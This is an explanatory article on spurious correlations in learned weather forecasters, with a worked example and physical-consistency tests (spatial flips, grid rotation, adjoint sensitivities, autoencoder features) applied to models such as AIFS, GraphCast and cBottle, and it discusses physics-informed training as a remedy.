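# Spurious correlations in learned weather forecasting, and physics-informed training as a remedy

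## What is a spurious correlation in a weather forecaster?

A weather forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how that state will change. For most of the computer age, forecasters have done this by solving the equations of air motion numerically. A newer method, which does better on many measures, uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network learns from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. People call these networks AI weather models, data-driven models or learned forecasters.

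Training adjusts a network to make accurate predictions, regardless of how it makes them. The network may therefore learn spurious correlations, which are relationships that hold in the training data but not because of physical cause and effect. These correlations can fail when conditions change.

*Variant Approach for Identifying Spurious Relations That Deep Learning Models Learn* (2021) gives two examples from image recognition. One classifier relied on a copyright tag on pictures of horses, and another sorted sugar beet leaves into healthy and diseased using parts of the image outside the leaves. Under the paper's definition, which also applies to weather, a value at one place and time has a causal relation to a value elsewhere if and only if one influences the other through some physical process. A correlation without such a relation is spurious. Spurious correlations are harder to recognize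 in the atmosphere than in these images, even for experts, because many of the true relationships are unknown or extremely complex. For example, pressure over the Atlantic does affect rain in Germany a day or two later, but a network that uses it may have learned either the physics or a coincidence in the training data.

### How a learned forecaster works

The whole method fits in one line:

x(t+Δt) = NN(x(t))

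Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, NN is the neural network, and Δt is the time step, usually between 6 and 24 hours. The state is a very long list of numbers. For example, according to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the current ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) takes in temperature, three wind components and geopotential (the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity) on 14 pressure levels, and humidity on 12. That makes 82 numbers above each point of a grid with a spacing of about 31 km, not counting surface fields such as sea-surface temperature and soil moisture. The network also receives latitude, longitude, time of day and day of year. These last inputs let it fit a relationship that holds only in one region and one season, whether or not a physical process causes it.

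To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds its own output back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. A 15-day AIFS forecast in 6-hour steps takes 60 passes through the network, and errors from each pass carry into the next.

The network trains on an archive of past weather states. It receives one state and predicts the next, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the archived state. An algorithm then changes the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the loss. The most common loss is the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − archive)² over all variables and grid points. Some developers use the absolute error, |forecast − archive|, which penalizes large errors less heavily. Both formulas measure only the size of the error, not how the network arrived at its prediction.

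When the weather a week ahead could go several ways, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities, which is smoother than any real weather. Squared error also penalizes a sharp storm in the wrong place twice, once where the storm is missing and once where it should not be. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges this smoothing, but ECMWF still trains the single-forecast version of AIFS with squared error. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) announced a switch from squared error to a different loss, together with training on rollouts out to 72 hours, and reported less blurring as one result.

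The archive is nearly always ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, known as a reanalysis. It is built from analyses, each a best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF makes an analysis by combining readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short forecast from its physics-based model (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). ERA5 repeats this procedure over past decades with a single version of the model, so that software upgrades don't cause jumps in the record.

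ECMWF trained the current AIFS ensemble for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then for 7,900 steps on its own operational analyses from 2018 to 2024, using no observations directly. The 44 years of ERA5 data contain only about 64,000 six-hour time steps. Neighbouring time steps are very similar, and all of them come from a single period of Earth's climate. If a coincidence lasts through that period, the archive contains no counterexample to correct the network.

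ERA5 is partly a model product, too. Where observations are sparse, the physics-based model fills the gaps, and its errors enter the archive. ECMWF met a related problem before it upgraded its physics-based model in May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when they started the old AIFS from the upgraded model's analysis (its estimate of the current atmosphere), AIFS's errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training on several months of the new analyses removed the problem, apart from a small loss of skill for temperature in the Arctic. This shows that part of the network's skill depended on the characteristics of one version of the analysis, but it does not prove that the network had learned a spurious correlation, since any model may do worse from an unfamiliar starting state.

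Some developers are trying to loosen this dependence. In September 2026, Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* presented a forecaster that takes in live satellite images and trains on weather-station readings as well as conventional analyses. ECMWF is testing a network that forecasts directly from observations. Instruments drift and stations move, so using observations changes which accidental patterns a network can pick up but does not eliminate them.

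A physics-based model, such as ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), also steps a state forward in time, but it calculates each new state from known equations. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations for motion, heat and mass in each cell, typically in steps of minutes. Processes that the grid cannot resolve, such as convection and cloud formation, are represented by approximate formulas called parameterizations. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that these formulas always deviate somewhat from the real process. So physics-based models also contain fitted relationships, which can fail in a new climate. But their underlying equations do not depend on when the data were collected, whereas a purely learned forecaster has only fitted relationships.

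### How good learned forecasters are in 2026

Learned forecasters have moved quickly from research into daily use. ECMWF began running the single-forecast AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025. An ensemble of 51 slightly varied forecasts, whose spread shows the range of possible outcomes, followed on 1 July 2025. At launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble beat leading physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%. In a later ECMWF scorecard, the largest improvements over the IFS ensemble were 25%, but temperature forecasts at 100 hPa, high in the atmosphere, were worse. Version 2 of both systems went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF upgraded the IFS on the same day and still runs it alongside the AIFS (ECMWF, 2026). The new AIFS also predicts ocean waves, with errors in wave height around 10% below those of the IFS, according to Clare and colleagues.

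The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, runs a learned global model called AIGFS, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid ensemble that combines learned and physics-based forecasts. In NOAA's evaluation (2025), the first version of AIGFS generally beat the agency's physics-based global model. It predicted tropical cyclone tracks markedly better five to six days ahead in the North Atlantic and the north-western Pacific, but its forecasts of cyclone intensity were somewhat worse. The National Weather Service reported better intensity forecasts from the July 2026 upgrade.

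The British Met Office is still developing its learned model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, FastNet is as accurate as the agency's main physics-based model on measures such as root-mean-square error.

Google has the longest record of any company. Google reports that its GraphCast model beat ECMWF's single physics-based forecast in more than 90% of the cases and variables tested, and that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of targets. WeatherNext 3 ranked first in live evaluations by the independent firm Brightband.

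Hurricane forecasters now rely on these models. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the National Hurricane Center's blended forecast did. She also quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, who is uneasy about depending on the model because "we like to know why you're getting the right answer". His concern applies even when the forecast is correct, so accuracy scores can't resolve it.

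### Three kinds of failure

Forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the actual weather. The standard measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. Anyone can compute it once the reference data are available.

A forecast is physically inconsistent when its fields break a physical law or balance, whether or not they are accurate. Checking the predicted fields against each other or against the starting state is enough to detect this, without any observations.

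A forecaster that relies on a spurious correlation may still produce accurate forecasts that break no physical law, because the flaw is in how it gets from input to output. To find it, researchers have to test what the forecaster depends on, for instance by altering its inputs and seeing how the forecast changes.

One failure can easily occur without the others. A physics-based model may place a storm 300 km too far east and still keep every field in balance. Conversely, the AIFS scored well enough to enter operational use before it had a realistic Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics. The circulation became realistic only with version 2; the previous version made vertical winds too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues note that the repair did not translate directly into better verification scores. Those scores alone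 would therefore not have revealed the fault.

### Conservation laws and balances

Most work on the physics of learned forecasters concerns three conservation laws and two balances. Under a conservation law, a quantity changes only through identifiable gains and losses.

For mass, the density ρ of the air in a small volume changes only when the wind **v** carries more air in than out, or the reverse:

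∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρ**v**)

The symbol ∇· measures net outflow. Summed over the globe the flows cancel, so the total mass of dry air stays constant.

For water, the total amount W held in the atmosphere grows with evaporation E and shrinks with precipitation P:

dW/dt = E − P

For energy, the total A (heat, potential energy, energy of motion and the latent heat stored in vapour) changes only through the net flows into the atmosphere from space and from the surface:

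dA/dt = F_top + F_surface

A forecast that predicts more rain than the total water held in the air and supplied by the surface violates the second of these equations, even if its rain map looks good.

The balances tie different fields together at a single moment. Hydrostatic balance is the near-exact balance between gravity and the vertical pressure gradient. Combined with the gas law, it fixes the thickness of an air layer by its temperature and moisture:

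Φ₂ − Φ₁ = R · T_v · ln(p₁/p₂)

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the geopotentials at the bottom and top of the layer, p₁ and p₂ the pressures there, R the gas constant for dry air, and T_v the layer's average temperature with a small correction for moisture. The layer between 1000 and 500 hPa is roughly the lower half of the atmosphere by mass. At an average of 270 K it is about 5,480 m thick, and each additional degree thickens it by about 20 m. If a forecast warms the layer by a degree without changing its thickness, the temperature and geopotential fields are inconsistent.

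Geostrophic balance is the approximate balance, away from the equator, between the horizontal pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation on the wind. It links wind speed to the slope of a pressure surface:

V = |∇Φ| / f

The number f measures the effect of rotation. It is zero at the equator and grows with latitude. At 45 degrees, a pressure surface that drops 100 m over 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of roughly 10 m/s, blowing along the contours rather than down the slope.

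These relations differ in how strictly a good forecast should obey them. The conservation laws are exact. Hydrostatic balance holds very closely except in small, violent motions such as thunderstorm updraughts. Geostrophic balance is only approximate, and a forecast that satisfied it perfectly would be wrong, because departures from it accompany the rising air that makes clouds and rain.

The two balances are also easier to check than the budgets, because they need only temperature, humidity, wind and geopotential, which are all standard outputs. ECMWF's list of outputs for the AIFS ensemble includes precipitation but no evaporation, and downward radiation at the surface but none at the top of the atmosphere, so nobody can close the water or energy budget from that output alone.

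### A spurious correlation in two inputs

The third failure is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a quantity C, say the flow of moisture towards a region, fully determines tomorrow's rain there. We measure both as departures from normal, in units that give C a variance of 1, so that the target is Y = C.

The forecaster does not receive C itself, only two inputs that depend on it. X1 is the physical signal, a noisy measurement of the moisture flow equal to C plus random noise of variance 1. X2 is a by-product of C that has no effect on the rain. For example, the model behind the archive might have a quirk that alters some other field whenever moisture is flowing in. X2 is less noisy than X1, equal to C plus noise of variance 0.25.

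Training looks for the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the forecast w₁X1 + w₂X2 as close as possible to Y in mean squared error. X1 has variance 2, X2 has variance 1.25, and the covariance of X1 with X2, like that of each input with Y, is 1. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = 1/6 and w₂ = 2/3. The by-product gets four times the weight of the physical signal because its noise has a quarter of the variance. The mean squared error is 1/6, or about 0.17.

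Now suppose conditions change, for example because an upgrade removes the quirk. X2 keeps its variance of 1.25 but is no longer related to C. The forecast still uses its old weights, so its error is the sum of (5/6)² from the share of C it now misses, (1/6)² from the noise in X1, and (2/3)² × 1.25 from X2. The total is 46/36, or about 1.28.

| Forecast rule | Error while the link holds | Error after it breaks |
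|---|---|---|
| Always guess zero (normal rain) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use X1 alone, weight 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best fit to both inputs, weights 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.17 | 1.28 |

The fit that was three times better than the physical signal alone is now worse than no forecast skill at all.

Developers usually test a forecaster on years they held back from training, but this does not expose the problem if the quirk was present in those years too. The score on them is then also 0.17, and every comparison favours the rule that relies on X2. More data of the same kind would not help, because the weights 1/6 and 2/3 are already the best possible for the training period. Checking each input separately would not help either, because X2 has the same average and spread as before and only its relation to X1 has changed.

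Even a test that included some of the new conditions could miss the problem. If the link were broken in one case out of ten, the two-input rule would average 0.28, still well below the 0.50 for X1 alone. It does worse than X1 alone only when the link fails in more than 30% of cases. A network that uses X2 is therefore minimizing its training loss, as intended, but people who need a forecast when the link is gone get a worse one.

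A real forecaster has millions of inputs and is not linear, so these numbers don't indicate how much spurious correlation today's systems contain. They show only that a model can contain a great deal of it and still get excellent scores.

### The claim that physics is the cure

In a 2024 survey of methods for explaining what weather and climate networks have learned, Yang and colleagues propose using physical knowledge to correct spurious correlations. They write that data-driven models "may learn spurious correlations" because the models do not encode physical equations, and that these correlations lead to forecasts that conflict with the laws of atmospheric science. Under their proposal, developers would use explanation methods to trace predictions back to the inputs and look for unreasonable dependencies. Where they found violations of physical consistency, they would add constraints and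 retrain the model, repeating the process until no faulty correlations remained.

The suggested constraints are now called physics-informed: a penalty in the loss for breaking a physical principle, a network with physics built into its structure, or a representation that respects conservation properties. The survey argues for this cycle but does not test it.

Yang and colleagues treat a spurious correlation as a cause of forecasts that conflict with physical law. If it always caused such forecasts, a constraint on the output would catch it. But in the two-input case, the forecast is a single amount of rain, and a wrong amount can be as consistent with physical law as the right one, both before and after the link breaks. A physical constraint could help there only if it changed the weights on X1 and X2, and a constraint on the output need not change them.

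## Do today's forecasters rely on non-physical relationships?

In the two-input case, the reliance on a by-product is visible in the weights. A real forecaster has millions of weights, none with a meaning of its own, so researchers can only look for such reliance indirectly. They move the weather to another part of the globe, measure how the forecast responds to small input changes, switch off parts of the network, or overwrite some fields mid-run. These tests show that some forecasters with excellent scores depend on things that play no part in the physics, such as the longitude of a weather system or the layout of the network's mesh. Other tests show that the same kind of network has learned a good deal of real dynamics. Nobody has yet measured how much of a forecaster's skill comes from real dynamics and how much from non-physical relationships.

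### Moving the weather to another place

The laws of air motion are the same over Canada as over Siberia. If the whole atmosphere, the continents, the sea-surface temperatures and the position of the Sun were all shifted halfway round the globe, the weather would develop in exactly the same way in its new location. A forecaster that has learned those laws should give the same forecast, shifted by the same amount.

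Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into three tests in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*. They reverse all the input data and boundary conditions in latitude, reverse them in longitude, or rotate them by 180° of longitude. Boundary conditions are the influences at the edge of the atmosphere, such as sea ice and ocean temperature. A deterministic model that generalizes in space gives the same prediction in each test as in the ordinary run, apart from rounding error. The researchers tested several models, some fully learned and some hybrid, which join a numerical equation solver to trained networks. Both kinds failed the tests, performing poorly and giving unphysical results. The researchers conclude that the models have probably learned local relationships that depend statistically on geographical location.

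A failure counts against a forecaster only if the altered world obeys the same laws as the real one. The rotation by 180° meets this condition, as long as the Sun's position moves by twelve hours as well. The two reversals are mirror images, and they need more care. Without friction and vertical motion, the horizontal wind obeys

du/dt = f v − ∂Φ/∂x
dv/dt = −f u − ∂Φ/∂y

Here u is the eastward wind, v the northward wind, x and y the distances east and north, and Φ the geopotential. The rotation term f is the same as in geostrophic balance, positive in the northern hemisphere and negative in the southern.

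Reversing latitude changes the signs of y and v. It also moves each weather system to the other hemisphere, where f has the opposite sign. Both equations still hold after these three changes. The mirrored world is therefore possible, provided that the season also changes, so that mirrored January weather receives July sunshine. Forecasters tend to do badly in this mirrored world because many common variables change sign. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021) warned that, for the same reason, machine-learning models often perform quite poorly in the hemisphere opposite the one where they were trained.

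Reversing longitude changes the sign of x and u, but f stays the same because every weather system stays at its own latitude. The equations would then hold only on a planet that spins the other way. For example, air circulates counterclockwise around a low-pressure system over the North Atlantic, and the rotation effect pushes that air outward against the inward pull of the pressure gradient. In the mirror image the air circulates clockwise, so on the real Earth both forces would push it inward and the system could not persist. A perfect forecaster would predict this, so its forecast would not be the mirror image of its forecast for the original system. *Physically Typed and Geometry-Aware Representations for Earth Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes temperature and pressure, which keep their values in a mirror image, from vorticity, the local spin of the air, which changes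 sign.

A user can reverse the planet's rotation in an equation solver by changing one number, but a purely learned forecaster usually has no input for the planet's rotation. Höver and colleagues state that they keep all aspects of the simulation physically consistent, but their conference abstract does not mention the planet's rotation. The longitude reversal is therefore weaker evidence against a purely learned model than the latitude reversal or the 180° rotation, where the correct answer is beyond dispute.

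Even a clear failure on the tests has two possible explanations. The network may rely on coincidences of place, for example that a certain region is usually wet. Or it may have learned correct physics separately for each region, with no rule that carries over to another. Such a network would fail the tests even though it used correct physics in its ordinary forecasts. Its forecasts could fail once a region's climate moved outside its own past range, which is why Höver and colleagues doubt that current models can simulate a changing regional climate. There is some evidence that rules do carry over. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), a network trained without the strongest storms of one ocean basin still showed some skill in forecasting them there.

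Hybrid models failed the tests, which shows that adding a solver does not guarantee independence from location. Before these results, they had seemed the most likely to pass. *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time*, an outline for a research project, suggested that NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model, might generalize because its network corrects one column of air at a time without information about the column's location. The outline also noted that nobody had flipped or rotated the planet to check.

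### Moving only the grid

Shifting the weather changes many things at once. A narrower test keeps the weather in place and moves the grid on which the network represents it. The grid has no effect on the atmosphere, so any change in the forecast beyond small numerical differences comes from the network.

*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) compares three versions of one model trained on a cubed sphere, a grid that projects the six faces of a cube onto the globe. The versions differed only in how they handled position and wind direction. One used a standard position encoding, the numbers a network uses to locate the patches of its grid relative to each other. The other two used an encoding designed for the sphere, and one of them also rotated wind vectors to match the local grid. The three versions performed almost equally well on the original grid.

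Then the researchers rotated the cube by 45°, which put every face, edge and corner over new geography, and ran the models without further training. Three hours into the forecast, the version with the standard encoding had nearly three times its original humidity error. It also produced a false band of rain in the tropics that raised tropical rainfall by 75%. The versions with the spherical encoding kept tropical rainfall within 10% of its original value, though their humidity error still rose by about half. Without the wind step, thin diagonal streaks of rain appeared near the equator. None of these problems had shown up in scores on the original grid, where the three models looked interchangeable. The forecasts came from a single starting date in October 2020, so the exact figures may vary, but the models clearly depended on the grid to very different degrees.

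Researchers who build networks for the sphere measure the same kind of dependence with a formula. Let R stand for a rotation of the globe and NN for the network. The difference

R⁻¹ NN(Rx) − NN(x)

compares a forecast from rotated input, turned back afterwards, with the ordinary forecast. It is zero for a network that treats all positions alike, a property known as equivariance. *Low-Rank Clebsch–Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) reports a relative error of 0.095 for SFNO, a widely used forecaster built on patterns that suit a sphere. A version that used the full range of spatial scales lowered it to 0.067. The same change cut the mean squared error of one-day forecasts from about 188 to 82, so in this case the network that treated positions more evenly was also the better forecaster. Since the change did more than reduce the dependence on position, the gain need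 not have come from equivariance.

According to *Dandelion* (2026), SFNO's design guarantees equivariance only for fields with a single number at each point, such as temperature. Wind has two components, east and north, and rotating the globe mixes them, so a wind that blew due east may then blow partly north. As a result, when researchers tested SFNO on idealized jet streams at six different tilts, its forecasts still disagreed after the researchers rotated them back to the same frame.

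Builders can often find the cause of errors of this kind in the design and remove it. A location rule that a network has learned from the data is harder to deal with, because no part of the design corresponds to it.

### Agreement without the mechanism

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) showed that a network can be trained to predict the past from the present with skill, so predictive skill alone does not show that a network follows causes to their effects. A comparison of learned climate models gives an unusually clear example of models getting a correct result without its cause. Unlike weather forecasters, which start each forecast from an observed atmosphere, these models simulate decades of weather from observed sea surface temperature and sea ice extent.

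The wind high above the equator switches between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months, a cycle known as the quasi-biennial oscillation. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, through waves that rise from below, and sea-surface temperature does not set its timing. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) compares how well several models follow the cycle. One of them, cBottle, had training data that ended in 2014. Its correlation with the ERA5 record was 0.98 in every simulation from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

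Since sea temperature does not drive the oscillation, a model given only the sea's state should get the phase right only about half the time. The network most likely learned which winds happened to accompany each month's pattern of sea temperature, a spurious correlation that stopped holding as soon as the training record ended.

Other results from the same comparison are less clear-cut. The stratosphere, the layer above most weather, has cooled over recent decades, and physics-based models attribute this to carbon dioxide and ozone. Most of the learned models also show cooling, although most of them receive no information about carbon dioxide. They presumably picked up the trend from something that changed at the same time. Two models reproduce the southward shift of the southern hemisphere's summer jet stream without the stronger temperature contrast that accompanies it in the standard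 explanation. That explanation may be incomplete, and the models may be partly right.

The findings show that ordinary training can produce a shortcut like cBottle's, with a correlation as high as 0.98, but they do not carry over directly to daily forecasting. A forecaster such as AIFS begins with the observed winds above the equator and only has to move them forward a few days, so it gains little from such a shortcut.

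Realistic-looking weather is poor evidence of realistic dynamics, as a video version of cBottle shows. The model generates 66 hours of weather at once, and a user can fix the first frame, the last frame or both. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) fixed pairs of frames that no real atmosphere could connect. When they specified a cyclone just north of the equator at the start and another south of it at the end, the model dissolved the first storm and created the second, and each step looked reasonable locally. When they fixed the Texas heatwave of August 2011 as the start and the Texas freeze of February 2021 as the end, it filled the gap of less than three days without any sign that the transition was impossible. This is what one would expect, because its developers had trained it to complete missing frames and never to reject bad ones.

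### Comparing sensitivities with an adjoint

The most direct way to find out what a forecast depends on is to calculate its sensitivity to the starting state. This is the gradient of one forecast quantity, J, such as the pressure at the centre of a storm two days ahead, with respect to every number in that state. In the two-input case, the sensitivities are the weights. The correct sensitivity to the by-product is zero, so a nonzero value indicates a fault that the forecast score does not show.

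For a forecast of n steps, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂x(0) = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_nᵀ ∂J/∂x(n)

where M_k is the matrix of derivatives of step k and ᵀ denotes its transpose. Reading from right to left, the calculation starts at the forecast and works back to the initial state. A physics-based model needs a separate program for this, its adjoint, which takes experts a long time to write and maintain. A neural network produces the gradient almost for free, through the same backpropagation algorithm that trains it. Weather centres care about these gradients for a practical reason too, because the adjoint helps them fit a model's starting state to observations.

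In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on the same simulations of two-dimensional Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which plumes rise and sink in a fluid with a hot bottom and a cold top. For each network, they computed how sensitive the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead was to the earlier temperature and velocity fields. They also wrote an adjoint for the simulator itself, which gives the correct sensitivities for comparison.

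All four networks forecast well, with an average relative error that stayed below about 0.12 over 100 steps. Their sensitivities were less accurate. Chen and colleagues scored the sensitivities in two ways. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two fields and equals 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. Relative L2 error is the size of the difference between the two fields divided by the size of the reference field, so a network with no sensitivity to anything would score 1.

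| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity with the adjoint | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | nearly 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | nearly 2 |

The best forecaster also had the best sensitivities, but the other models ranked differently on the two measures. Swin Transformer forecast almost as accurately as IFactFormer-RB over these 20 steps, yet its sensitivities matched the adjoint no better than those of the worst forecaster. The adjoint traced the target's temperature back to one elongated band of fluid upstream that later moved into the region. Swin Transformer's sensitivities instead formed scattered patches of opposite signs, with exaggerated values close to the target.

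The two scores together also give a rough idea of how large the learned sensitivities were. If a field has r times the amplitude of the reference and a cosine similarity of c, its relative error e satisfies

e² = 1 + r² − 2rc

This gives an r of about 2 for Swin Transformer and FNO, so they responded about twice as strongly as the real fluid. Their responses were also mostly in the wrong places. For IFactFormer-RB, r is about 0.8. These values come from averages over many cases and are approximate.

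The networks' gradients also predict how they respond to changes of a realistic size. Chen and colleagues added finite perturbations to the starting state and ran both the simulator and the networks forward. Each network's response closely followed its own gradient, and the ranking stayed the same at every size of perturbation. An ensemble run with a network that has false sensitivities will therefore misrepresent how uncertain the forecast is.

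However, a false sensitivity does not always come from a damaging spurious correlation. Suppose two inputs always move together in the training data, as the thickness of an air layer and its temperature do under hydrostatic balance. If X1 and X2 are always equal, the rules X1, X2 and 3X1 − 2X2 give identical forecasts on every case in the archive, so training cannot distinguish them, even though their gradients differ. The third rule looks unphysical in a sensitivity test but works as well as the others until something separates the two inputs, such as an error in the starting state or an observation that corrects one field but not the other. The test therefore finds dependencies that could cause errors as well as those that already do.

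The convection experiment is very different from the real atmosphere, but it avoids a problem that affects every comparison on real weather. In those comparisons, the learned forecaster and the nearest available adjoint belong to different systems, with different resolutions, variables and represented processes. Any of these differences can make their sensitivities differ, even if the network has learned nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found unphysical behaviour in learned weather models, both in the adjoint and in its forward counterpart, the tangent-linear model, which carries a small change in the starting state forward in time. They argue that such comparisons cannot show whether the learned gradients are to blame.

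Agreement between a learned forecaster and a physics-based model is easier to interpret than disagreement, because two systems that different are unlikely to agree by accident. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. They compared a learned forecaster's sensitivities to conditions 36 hours before the target time with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model. The two had very similar structures, and perturbations based on either affected the storm in similar ways. This is good evidence that the forecaster had learned real links between the storm and its surroundings, but it comes from one storm and a lead time too short for errors to build up much.

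Where no adjoint exists, researchers must rely on indirect checks. Chen and colleagues examined a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 20 months ahead. They checked whether its sensitivities were similar from one El Niño to the next, predicted the network's response to finite perturbations, and matched the known precursors of El Niño. The network passed all three checks, but only the comparison with known precursors tests the physics, since a network with a stable but spurious dependency would pass the other two.

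### Parts of GraphCast that follow the mesh, not the weather

A sensitivity shows which inputs matter, but not how the network uses them. To learn that, researchers examine the network's internal values. GraphCast first transfers the weather from its latitude–longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, and stores 512 numbers at each point. None of these numbers has a recognizable meaning on its own.

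A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to make them readable. It learns a long dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each list of 512 numbers h as a weighted sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers call each pattern a feature, and say that it fires where its weight is above zero. If a feature fires mostly inside hurricanes, they may label it a hurricane feature. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained such an autoencoder on GraphCast. They found features for tropical cyclones and for the daily and seasonal cycles. They also found a stranger kind that fired at the same mesh points whatever the weather.

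In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on these "grid-locked" features. They rotated the atmospheric input by five different angles of longitude and found six features that stayed in place at every angle instead of moving with the weather. They then set each one to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast and measured the error in z500, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and a standard summary of large-scale weather. Removing one of them raised the global error by 1.50 m, or 19%, while removing a different feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference.

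GraphCast's accuracy therefore depends in part on something with no counterpart in the atmosphere. It is less clear whether this dependence is spurious. A feature that marks certain mesh points may help GraphCast pass information from one region to another without representing the weather there. Gu and Last raise this possibility, but the evidence for it is thin. In a first check, removing a grid-locked feature hardly changed the effect of strengthening a weather-related one. Such a feature might do no harm in a warmer climate, since the mesh stays the same.

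The 19% figure is also the largest effect shown. Many grid-locked features, especially those that cover small areas, had less influence. The test used six starting dates in 2020 and one forecaster. Setting a feature to zero also puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, and some of the added error may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from losing the feature's information. Gu and Last reduced this risk by pairing each feature with a matched control, but they could not remove it.

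### Replacing fields in the middle of a forecast

In the atmosphere, temperature, wind and pressure constrain each other. If a forecast has drifted from the truth, repeatedly replacing its temperature field with the true one should therefore bring a sound model's winds and pressures closer to the truth as well. Forecasters have long used this property to bring observations into physics-based models. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) applies the idea to four learned models: Nvidia's FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora, Prithvi WxC from IBM and NASA, and GraphCast.

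In one of these experiments, the researchers replaced GraphCast's temperatures on all 37 pressure levels with ERA5 values every six hours, starting on day 30 of a long rollout. The true temperatures made the forecast much worse, and the errors in geopotential and wind grew. Replacing the wind or the geopotential did not cause this runaway error growth.

To find the source, the researchers divided the error for each variable, level and region by its natural variability. The largest anomaly was in temperature at 50 hPa near the South Pole, where the ratio was 1.86, compared with roughly 0.9 elsewhere. GraphCast has a known weakness there because all the grid points at the pole, one for each longitude, map to a single position, which distorts the transfer to the mesh. The researchers suggest that the model may not damp the local disturbance before the next replacement. They repeated the experiment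 without replacing the top 11 levels.

This test examines how a forecaster relates one field to another, which ordinary verification does not measure. Its weakness is that a sudden change in temperature with no matching change in pressure breaks hydrostatic balance, and physics-based models also need time to recover from it. A failure that starts at the pole is therefore better evidence of an awkward design than of a missing physical relationship.

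### Evidence that the networks have learned real dynamics

If learned forecasters worked by matching patterns from the archive, they should go wrong in situations the archive does not contain. In *Dynamical tests of a deep learning weather prediction model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested this on Pangu-Weather, Huawei's forecaster. They gave it averaged, steady conditions instead of real weather, then added simple disturbances whose expected effects are described in textbooks.

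Hakim and Masanam concluded from four experiments that the model had encoded realistic physics. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the expected pair of large gyres near the heating, together with waves that spread to higher latitudes. A small disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a cyclone with fronts. When they changed only the height of the 500 hPa surface, with the air at rest, winds developed within about six hours and came into balance with the pressure. Weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic turned into hurricanes, but not when they removed the moisture from the air.

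The hurricane experiment is the most persuasive of these. Real hurricanes draw their energy from water vapour, and no reanalysis contains a perfectly dry atmosphere, so the network cannot have copied this response from an example. However, the researchers judged most of the results across these experiments by whether they resembled the theory, and a response can resemble the theory and still have the wrong strength. The learned climate models in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* also produce the gyres that tropical heating should cause, but nearly all make them too weak.

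That comparison also provides some evidence that these models have learned physics. In physics-based models, simulations with more moisture near the surface warm more in the upper tropical atmosphere, with a correlation of 0.60. The learned models show the same relationship, with a correlation of 0.50, though ERA5 itself does not follow it closely. A network that had only memorized ERA5 would be unlikely to reproduce it.

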